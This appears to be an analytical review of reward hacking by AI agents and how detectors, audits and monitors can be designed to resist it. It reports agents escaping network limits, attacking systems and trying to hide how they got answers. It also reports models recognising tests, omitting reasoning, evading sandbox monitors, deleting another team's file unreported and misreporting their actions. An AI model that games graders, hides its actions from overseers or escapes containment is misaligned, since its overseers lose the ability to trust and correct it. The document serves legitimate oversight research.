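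In the Countdown-Code environment, Li and colleagues also tried a much larger penalty on randomly chosen answers. It reduced hacking, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than when they used the same audit budget to check the low-passing groups first. Severe random penalties can therefore deter hacking but also hinder honest learning.

False alarms add to that cost. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants who can either improve their qualifications or fake them. In one example, improving costs 0.6, while faking costs 0.2 plus the chance of detection times the stakes of 2. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, faking costs 0.3 in total, so the applicant fakes, but at 40 per cent it costs 1.0 and the applicant improves instead.

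Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare audits with severe penalties deter as well as frequent audits with mild ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that these two policies differ in how much they harm honest applicants who are wrongly accused. Once auditing is strong enough to deter faking, more of it only adds to that harm. The best audit policy can therefore leave some fraud in place.

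### The Hugging Face incident

Gans and Holden recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to exploit designated vulnerabilities and submit the answers they found. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

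Gans and Holden report that many of the agents had already obtained the answers through unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had got the answers and wanted to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. The prospect of an audit changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was attempted concealment.

In Gans and Holden's reading, the first of their conditions held, because the evidence of the main violation survived those attempts, but the other two failed. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away only their credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they had little credit to lose. Agents that believed they had already been disqualified had nothing more to lose. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made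 it worth learning about.

This reading explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers, but it assumes that agents weigh sanctions against gains. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a sanction written into an agent's objective may not change which action the agent prefers. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that Gans and Holden did not test their proposed controls in a working company network.

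### Credit for stopping

The incident suggests a remedy that requires no further audits: giving the agent some credit for stopping. If a task has no authorised solution and stopping earns nothing, an agent loses nothing by trying a hack, as long as it risks only the task's reward and the attempt has no other downside. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 and the developer catches 80 per cent of attempts. A hack then earns 0.2 on average, so a credit of 0.3 makes stopping the better choice.

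Gans and Holden note earlier work on law enforcement in which a better legal alternative reduced both crime and efforts to avoid detection. Credit for stopping could likewise reduce hacking without encouraging concealment. This can work even when the agent can erase the evidence, but the credit must then exceed the full gain from the hack minus what the agent loses by erasing the evidence.

But an agent may also stop on tasks it could have solved. With a credit of 0.3, stopping earns more reward on average than an honest attempt with a 25 per cent chance of success. Developers could give the credit only when a task has no authorised solution, but they would need to know which tasks those are.

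### Randomised detectors and hidden tests

Choosing a detector at random can help when a single detector has a blind spot. Suppose one detector catches only hacks of kind A and another catches only kind B. An agent facing the first can always use a hack of kind B, so no penalty will deter it. If the developer secretly picks one of the two at random for each run, every hack has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. A penalty of more than twice the reward for passing then makes any hack worse than an honest failure, provided that false alarms are negligible. This works only if the agent cannot learn which detector was picked and the detectors do not share a blind spot.

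A random mixture of detectors can also be stable when no single detector is. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that if the loss is convex, a stable mixture always exists, even if the agent's behaviour jumps at a threshold. In the earlier example with two kinds of hack, the developer could choose between estimates of 0.5 and 0.499 with equal probability. Half the resulting hacks are A and half are B. On these hacks, no single estimate has an average loss more than 0.0005 below the mixture's.

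Farina and Perdomo's method finds such a mixture after a number of deployments that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. But they note that when behaviour responds strongly, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A stable mixture can still be inaccurate. In the example, the developer can't tell from its estimate of about one half which kind of hack will come next.

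Developers can also hide from an agent whether a task is a test or real. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an agent that cannot tell the difference. If it misbehaves with probability *m* in both cases, the chance that it passes one test and then misbehaves in deployment is *m*(1 − *m*), at most 25 per cent. With nine tests, the chance falls to *m*(1 − *m*)⁹, at most 3.9 per cent. According to the abstract of a talk on the model, published by Oxford Talks, extra tests both expose more misaligned agents and curb their misbehaviour. The benefit disappears if agents recognise the tests, as some already do.

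### Retraining against an artificial adversary

Using data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can also make retraining more stable. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that this converges in a wider range of cases. Suppose the agent responds in the opposite direction to the detector, so that the next value is 1 − 1.2*x*. Ordinary retraining overshoots by more each time, but fitting to the latest two rounds together settles at about 0.45. In the earlier case of 1 + 1.2*x*, the same change only slows the growth.

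*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) retrains a detector before the main training begins. One language model, the Hacker, is trained to score highly on a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognise the Hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor updates only when the Hacker is succeeding, and it also trains on stored examples of earlier hacks that were hard to detect. To keep the two from cycling through the same strategies, the Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of the Auditor's past versions.

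Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and use it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while they train a new policy. On coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, they obtained these results:

| Training method | Answers that gamed the tests | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
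| With the reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Some gaming remained after the reward model was retrained on the Hacker's answers. The Auditor roughly halved it, so its benefit did not come only from better examples. The Auditor also preserved honest performance, but the final policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the initial model.

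Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate adversary will withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. That is plausible when the Hacker and the later policy are equally capable, as they were here. A more capable policy might discover hacks that the Hacker missed, and a frozen Auditor could not learn from them. If the developers resumed retraining to catch those hacks, the Auditor would again be learning from a policy that adapts to it, and there is no guarantee that this process would converge.

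## Whether more capable agents are harder to monitor

How well a detector withstands optimisation depends partly on how capable the agent is. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, studies this question under the name "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

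How hard an agent is to monitor is separate from how often it hacks. If an agent hacks in a share *h* of its runs and the detector has recall *r*, missed hacks make up *h*(1 − *r*) of all runs. Suppose an older agent hacks in 20 per cent of runs and the detector catches 90 per cent of those hacks, while a newer agent hacks in 1 per cent of runs and the detector catches 40 per cent. The newer agent is harder to monitor, but its hacks go undetected in 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent for the older one. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), written when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor.

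The novelty argument is one reason to expect recall to fall as agents improve, and Pan and colleagues' 2022 experiments are a reason to expect more hacking. Three further arguments are about monitoring itself.

### Recognising tests

1. More capable agents are better at recognising when they are in a test.
2. An agent that recognises a test hacks less in it than it would in ordinary use.
3. Developers estimate hacking rates, and choose detectors' thresholds, largely from tests.
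4. Their estimates are therefore too optimistic, and the error grows with capability.

Recent models think about being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's December report on monitoring, gives results from tests of unreleased models. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

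A model can often consider that it might be in a test without being able to recognise when it is. Suppose a model raises the possibility in 96 per cent of tests and 90 per cent of real tasks, and half its runs are tests. When it does so, the chance that it is in a test is only 52 per cent. The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes only from a test, so it shows that the model was suspicious but not that it could tell tests from real work.

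Evidence that agents change their behaviour when they recognise a test or monitor is more mixed. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives hand-picked examples of models that treated a conflict between users' and graders' preferences as a test. One model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. But the coding models that Gui studied recognised their sandbox and tried to hack it anyway.

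If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, this also affects an anomaly detector's reference data. If reviewers collect a thousand acceptable runs from tests that the agent recognised, those runs show how it works when it expects scrutiny. Honest runs in ordinary use could then look unusual, and developers would underestimate the false-positive rate.

Developers do not have to rely on tests alone. AIAIAI.FYI lists three other checks at OpenAI: monitoring during training, monitoring during internal use, and using auditing agents to search for misbehaviour. Realistic data and tool responses also remove some of the inconsistencies that let an agent recognise a test. An agent that suspects a test in nearly every real task has a reason to behave well in real tasks too. The argument therefore holds only if agents can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and a high rate of suspicion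 inside tests does not show that they can.

### Leaving less evidence

The second argument is that more capable agents need to write down less reasoning to do the same work, and can better control what they write. Detectors often depend on this reasoning. GPT-5.4, for example, caught fewer of the *Terminal Wrench* hacks when it could not read the agent's reasoning. Unless agents' actions become more revealing, detectors that rely on written reasoning will catch fewer hacks as agents become more capable.

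AISI tested how well models reason without writing anything down, using mathematics problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Both times are estimates and can't be converted directly into the difficulty of planning a hack, but an increase this large within a few generations of models is hard to dismiss.

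AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that this result covers only models given explicit instructions, and that AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

A model's written reasoning can be uninformative even when the model has not been told to hide it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models often took a forbidden action without writing any reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it decides for each action how much reasoning to produce. In other cases, a model wrote that an action might be cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge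 what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Written reasoning can be a poor record even without a monitor or any attempt to mislead one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models solving school mathematics often reached the right answer through invalid written steps, and did so more often on harder problems. The paper also cites an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on documents that merely described a monitor learned, without any penalty, to leave their misbehaviour out of their reasoning.

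Developers report the same decline. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had altered its reasoning record. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

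### What the sandbox test measured

AISI also tested a monitor that could read agents' actions but not their reasoning. The researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what an agent can reach and do. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent. A newer model code-named Derwent, whose developer AISI did not disclose, did so in 32 per cent.

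These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without the usual safeguards, so the results are evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often the released version would try to escape.

The rise from below 15 to 45 per cent also combines two abilities, because an attempt counts only if the agent escapes and the monitor misses it. Suppose an older model escapes in 20 per cent of attempts and a newer one in 60 per cent, and the monitor misses three-quarters of escapes by either model. The share of attempts that end in an unnoticed escape then rises from 15 to 45 per cent with no change in the monitor's recall. To establish that the newer model is harder to monitor, one would need to know what share of each model's escapes set off an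 alarm.

In the same test, however, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. Longer and more complicated misbehaviour involves more actions, and each one gives the monitor another chance to detect it.

Similar limits apply to hidden reasoning. Whether an agent can hide its reasoning about a hack depends on how much reasoning the hack needs compared with how much the agent can do without writing. An agent that can plan a simple hack silently may still have to write out the plan for a long one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who derived a bound on how much step-by-step computation a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can do without writing. The bound allows unwritten reasoning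 to grow, but not indefinitely for a given network.

Training can also make models easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues applied their reward for informative reasoning both to models that had learned concealment and to models that had not. On three benchmarks, it helped detectors predict safety-related behaviour more accurately from the models' reasoning and from their activations. Declining visibility therefore results partly from how developers train models. But AISI saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself, and developers who want readable reasoning may have to give up something else.

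### When the overseer is weaker than the agent

1. Developers have no overseer that they already trust and that matches their newest agent in ability.
2. Recognising a hack takes some of the same ability as inventing it.
3. Agents improve faster than their overseers.
4. Detectors' recall therefore falls.

The first step is close to true by definition, because people need time to check an overseer before they can trust it. Developers can use a new model to monitor other copies of itself, but that model may share the agent's faults. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical, so the gap in raw ability between overseer and agent is often small. The gap is larger when the overseer is a person reading a long record, or a cheap model that has to check every run.

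A chess rating system gives a simple way to see what follows from a gap. Let *A* be the agent's rating at hacking unnoticed and *O* the overseer's rating at noticing. Suppose the overseer catches a hack with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400)).

Recall of 90 per cent then means that the overseer is about 382 points ahead of the agent. If each new generation adds 400 points to the agent and 300 to the overseer, recall falls to 84 per cent after one generation and 47 per cent after four. If both gain 400 points, the overseer's lead doesn't change and recall stays at 90 per cent, however capable the agent becomes.

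Some evidence suggests that more capable agents might be harder to monitor. The checker cited by Gupta and Joshi was much worse at rejecting a stronger model's wrong answers than a weaker model's. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to describe how oversight was likely to erode unless developers intervened. Taylor judged present oversight "Not great, not terrible" in a personal comment on the report. People can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave and find the hidden goals that researchers build into models. Taylor considered growing capability the main threat to oversight, including models' ability to subvert it and to do tasks that people find hard to understand.

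The argument is weakest where it assumes that noticing a hack takes as much ability as inventing it. An agent may need great skill to find a way of altering its tests, but a simple program can detect the change by comparing the test files before and after the run. Belenky and colleagues' small network could match GPT-5.4 at detecting hacks like those in the network's training data. The gap in ability between agent and monitor matters more when the only evidence is the quality of the work itself, as in a subtly wrong research result.

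A more capable overseer does not guarantee success either. Wong and colleagues found that a small model learned to get past a far larger judge. Access to the judge's verdicts outweighed the difference in size, which is evidence that oversight does not depend only on general ability.

Defenders also have advantages. A better language model can serve as a better judge, so the progress that improves agents also improves detectors. Developers can also examine many runs together. If an agent hacks in 30 runs and a detector has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 96 per cent. In practice, a detector's misses tend to be correlated, which lowers that chance, but a repeated hack still gives investigators much more evidence than a single event.

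Developers can also inspect a model's internal states, which the agent cannot simply leave out the way it can leave out text. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used an activation monitor while training Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor detected signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers detected different internal representations for environments that were easier to hack and those that were harder. These signals could compensate for some of the reasoning missing from the model's text, provided training does not also reward the model for changing them.

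### How often current models hack

None of the three arguments implies that capable agents hack more. The best recent figures for the leading models are low. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported these rates:

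| Model | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

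The small differences among the models with the lowest hacking rates may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent represents one hack in 125 runs, its interval reaches about 4.4 per cent, so the tracker does not clearly separate it from the two Claude models. Chance cannot explain the gap between 4 and 60 per cent, and neither can a general rule that more capable models hack more, since some of the strongest models have the lowest rates.

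AISI's tests from July 2026 gave a narrower range. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within rules about what they could attack, and an automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1 per cent
- GPT-5.5: 11.4 per cent
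- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6 per cent
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1 per cent
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8 per cent

With 475 independent runs, the sampling error on each rate is roughly two to three percentage points, so the rates for the three OpenAI models are hard to distinguish. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large effect on cheating. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The rates include both successful and failed attempts to cheat.

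An impossible task can bring out extreme behaviour. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage, and it triggered an alert from ordinary security monitoring, which didn't depend on judging the model's reasoning.

An earlier benchmark also found large differences between developers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that required tools and offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Reward hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. These three sets of results can't be combined into one trend because their tasks and definitions differ. Within Gray Swan's tests, though, the rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 14.1 per cent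 in version 5 to 4.1 per cent in version 5.5.

### Training and reward-seeking

A low rate would be less reassuring if the model behaved well only because it expected a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor in deployment, so reward-seeking covers an agent that adjusts its behaviour to a detector.

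Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which graders prefer one behaviour and users or company leaders prefer the opposite.
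2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on those documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks.
4. They compare how often each copy follows the grader's supposed preference.

Fine-tuning is meant to make the belief part of the model's background knowledge. If the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might recognise the experiment and choose whatever it thought the experimenters wanted. Using two opposed authorities also matters, because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

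For matters of coding style, they measure the difference in log-odds. Let *R*₁ be the rate of a feature, such as double quotation marks, in the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other authority does not. Let *R*₂ be its rate in the copy with the opposite beliefs. The measure is

ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

With rates of 70 and 30 per cent, it equals 0.85 − (−0.85), or about 1.7. A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please.

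They then applied it to snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 aimed at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or leaders as training went on. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

The most striking result came from a test in which the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

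The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning for capability can increase reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that capability itself does, because the same training changed both capability and reward-seeking. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Safety training might reduce the effect, but it might also teach a model what graders look for in safety tests, which is why Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove.

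For a detector, the 9 per cent figure is as important as the 87. A reward-seeking agent that believes a detector will catch and penalise hacks may hack very little. The developers would get the behaviour they want, but only as long as the agent kept believing this. If the agent learned that some kinds of run went unchecked, it could hack far more often in them, and few of those hacks would appear in the developers' records.

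### Reading a falling rate

A fall in measured hacking is therefore compatible with very different changes in the agent. Let *w* be the share of runs in which the agent hacks when it does not recognise a test, and *s* the share of tests it recognises. Assume for simplicity that it never hacks a test it recognises. If the detector used to count hacks has recall *r*, the measured rate is

*w*(1 − *s*)*r*.

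| Agent | Hacks when it sees no test (*w*) | Tests recognised (*s*) | Hacks caught (*r*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 10% | 0% | 80% | 8% |
| Newer agent that behaves better | 2.5% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Newer agent that recognises tests | 10% | 75% | 80% | 2% |
| Newer agent that hides hacks better | 10% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

All three newer agents have the same measured rate, but only one is safer in ordinary use. Developers cannot tell from that rate alone which one they have. Real models could combine all three changes.

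Changing whether the agent believes it is being observed would help to show whether it has become better behaved or behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it has become better behaved, it should hack about equally often whatever it believes. If its good behaviour depends on recognising tests, it should hack more often when it believes nobody is observing its work. The easiest way to try to change this belief is to add a sentence to the prompt, but the agent may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues used documents, which are a stronger method, but found that even the resulting beliefs sometimes failed to surface during a task.

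Developers could also intervene on internal states. Højmark and colleagues report that steering Fable 5's activations away from its representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. If the same intervention made the model hack more often in a test, that would suggest awareness of the grader had been suppressing the hacking. Researchers would have to check that the intervention had not merely made the model worse at its task.

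These comparisons need many runs when the rates are low. A developer needs about 140 independent runs under each belief to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 10 per cent at the usual level of significance. Distinguishing 0.8 per cent from 4 per cent takes about 360 runs under each belief. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios with five repetitions are enough to rank the worst models below the best, but testing why the best ones score so well would require a larger study.

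Changing the agent's beliefs does not reveal hacks that the detector would miss either way. To find those, developers need a second check with different weaknesses, such as close human review of a random sample of unflagged runs. In the example, the agent that hides its hacks would have unflagged hacks in 8 per cent of all runs, while the better-behaved agent would have them in 0.5 per cent. Reviewers who could recognise the hacks would probably find about 16 in a sample of 200 unflagged runs from the first agent and one in a sample of the same size from the second.

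Auditing an agent's ordinary work is the most direct way to check whether it behaves as it did in tests. Audit results are also the hardest to interpret, because real tasks differ from tests in difficulty and in opportunities for hacking. A developer could reduce this problem by rebuilding a sample of real tasks as tests and comparing how often the agent hacks each version. If the agent hacked the originals more often than the copies, under equally thorough review, its low rate of hacking in tests would be partly due to its ability to recognise them.

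## What an adversarially robust detector would require

To test whether a detector is adversarially robust, developers must first decide how well it needs to perform and how much optimisation pressure it must withstand.

### The requirement

Let Π(*B*) be the set of policies that an amount of optimisation pressure *B* can produce, and let *D*(π) be the probability that the detector flags policy π. The detector is robust at pressure *B* if

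*D*(π) ≥ ρ for every unacceptable policy in Π(*B*), and

*D*(π) ≤ φ for every acceptable policy in Π(*B*).

Here ρ is the lowest detection probability the developers will tolerate, and φ is the highest false alarm rate they will tolerate. A detector has to meet both conditions, because flagging everything would satisfy the first and flagging nothing would satisfy the second.

Suppose a policy is acceptable if it never hacks and unacceptable if it hacks in at least 1 per cent of runs, leaving aside the cases in between. The detector examines 500 runs and flags the policy if it flags any of them. If it catches 80 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags one honest run in 10,000, it flags a policy that hacks in 1 per cent of runs about 98 per cent of the time, and a policy that never hacks about 5 per cent of the time. But an adversarially robust detector must work on every policy that training can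 reach. If training can move the agent to hacks that the detector catches only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of flagging a policy that hacks in 1 per cent of runs falls to about 26 per cent.

Developers can state *B* as a divergence from the initial policy, as the number of runs the agent samples while the detector affects its reward, or as what the agent knows about the detector. More pressure lets the agent reach more policies, so the guarantee can only weaken as *B* grows, and a claim of robustness is incomplete without a stated *B*.

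More capable systems are not necessarily more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. An opponent trained with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's computing power beat it in 97 per cent of games.

Developers can try to meet the requirement by limiting how far the agent departs from a trusted policy, by measuring something harder to disguise than behaviour, or by keeping the detector's outputs out of any process that optimises the agent.

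### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Research on image classification gives a reason to doubt that detection is an easy substitute for a system that resists manipulation. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting such inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, though many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

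In Tramèr's setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image if it labels the original correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image, and if it accepts the image, return its label.
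2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that label.

Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved the image by at most 4. The search covers only images within 4 of the attacked image, so all of them are within 8 of the original. Within that distance the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so any accepted image the search finds has the right label. The search always finds one, because the original is within 4 of the attacked image.

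Searching every nearby image would take far too much computation, so the construction does not provide a practical classifier. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data is the main obstacle to robust classifiers. A claim of robust detection is therefore about as surprising as the claim of robust classification it implies.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75 per cent at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several.

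The proof carries over to agents only in part. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of edits needed to turn one record of a run into another is such a distance. The proof also assumes that the correct label stays the same over the whole distance. This holds for images, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but it can fail for agents, because changing one line of a test file can turn a legitimate fix into a hack.

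The theorem can apply to edits that leave the right verdict unchanged, such as rewording an explanation. For those edits, a grader that can decline to score an answer is about as hard to make robust as one that must always give a score, apart from the factor of two in distance. Adding a detector to an exploitable grader is therefore not an easy alternative to building a better grader. The theorem concerns the worst input near each example. Training tends to find hacks that work across many tasks, which is a weaker form of attack, so the theorem does not show that every detector for agents must fail.

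### Deriving a guarantee from distance

If developers keep an agent close enough to a trusted policy, they can sometimes guarantee that it outperforms that policy, however the agent was optimised. *Correlated Proxies* derives such a bound in only a few steps.

Let *x* be a state-action pair, and let μ₀(*x*) and μ(*x*) be how often the trusted policy and the agent's policy produce it. Let *t*(*x*) be the true reward and *p*(*x*) the proxy, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, and let *r* be their correlation under that policy. Let *e*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) − *r t*(*x*), the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for.

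1. Under the trusted policy, *e* has mean 0 and variance 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*².
2. The agent's proxy gain minus *r* times its true gain equals Σ μ(*x*)*e*(*x*). Because *e* averages zero under the trusted policy, this also equals Σ (μ(*x*) − μ₀(*x*))*e*(*x*).
3. Write each term as √μ₀ *e* multiplied by (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √(Σ μ₀*e*²) × √(Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀).
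4. The first factor is √(1 − *r*²), and the second is √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)) / *r*.

With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, a divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1.0. At a divergence of 25, the bound is (2 − 3)/0.8 = −1.25, so it guarantees no improvement. The same inequality, applied to the proxy alone, shows that the proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so 2 is the largest possible gain at a divergence of 4. When *r* is 0.8, the guarantee is positive only if the agent achieves more than 60 per cent of the maximum proxy gain for its divergence. When *r* is 0.5, it needs more than 87 per cent.

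Developers can use the bound as a detector by flagging every policy whose proxy gain is below √((1 − *r*²) χ²). This flags every policy that earns lower true reward than the trusted one, whatever pressure produced it. If "unacceptable" means worse than the trusted policy on average, the detector meets the first half of the robustness requirement with ρ = 1.

It does not meet the second half, because the rule can also flag good policies. For example, an agent might spend two-thirds of its time on bugs and one-third on other work. A repaired bug has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, a botched repair has −1 and 0, and other work has 0 and −1. The trusted policy repairs half the bugs, which makes the correlation between true and proxy reward 0.5. A policy that repairs all of them gains 0.82 standard deviations of true reward, but the bound gives −0.60, so the rule flags it. *Correlated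 Proxies* proves that such environments exist for every correlation between 0 and 1.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent does only things the trusted policy sometimes does, and that developers know *r* and χ². They can estimate *r* by having people grade a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour, which has not been optimised against their judgement. The χ² divergence is harder to estimate. The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* use a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and the agent trains against the resulting estimate. The second network keeps learning as the agent changes, but it is now subject to the optimisation pressure that the bound was supposed to withstand.

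A limit on the chi-squared divergence restrains rare hacks much more than a limit on KL divergence does. In the earlier example, missed hacks could rise from 0.02 to 10 per cent of runs at a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats. The same change has a chi-squared divergence of about 50. A chi-squared limit of 4 would hold those hacks to about 2.8 per cent of runs.

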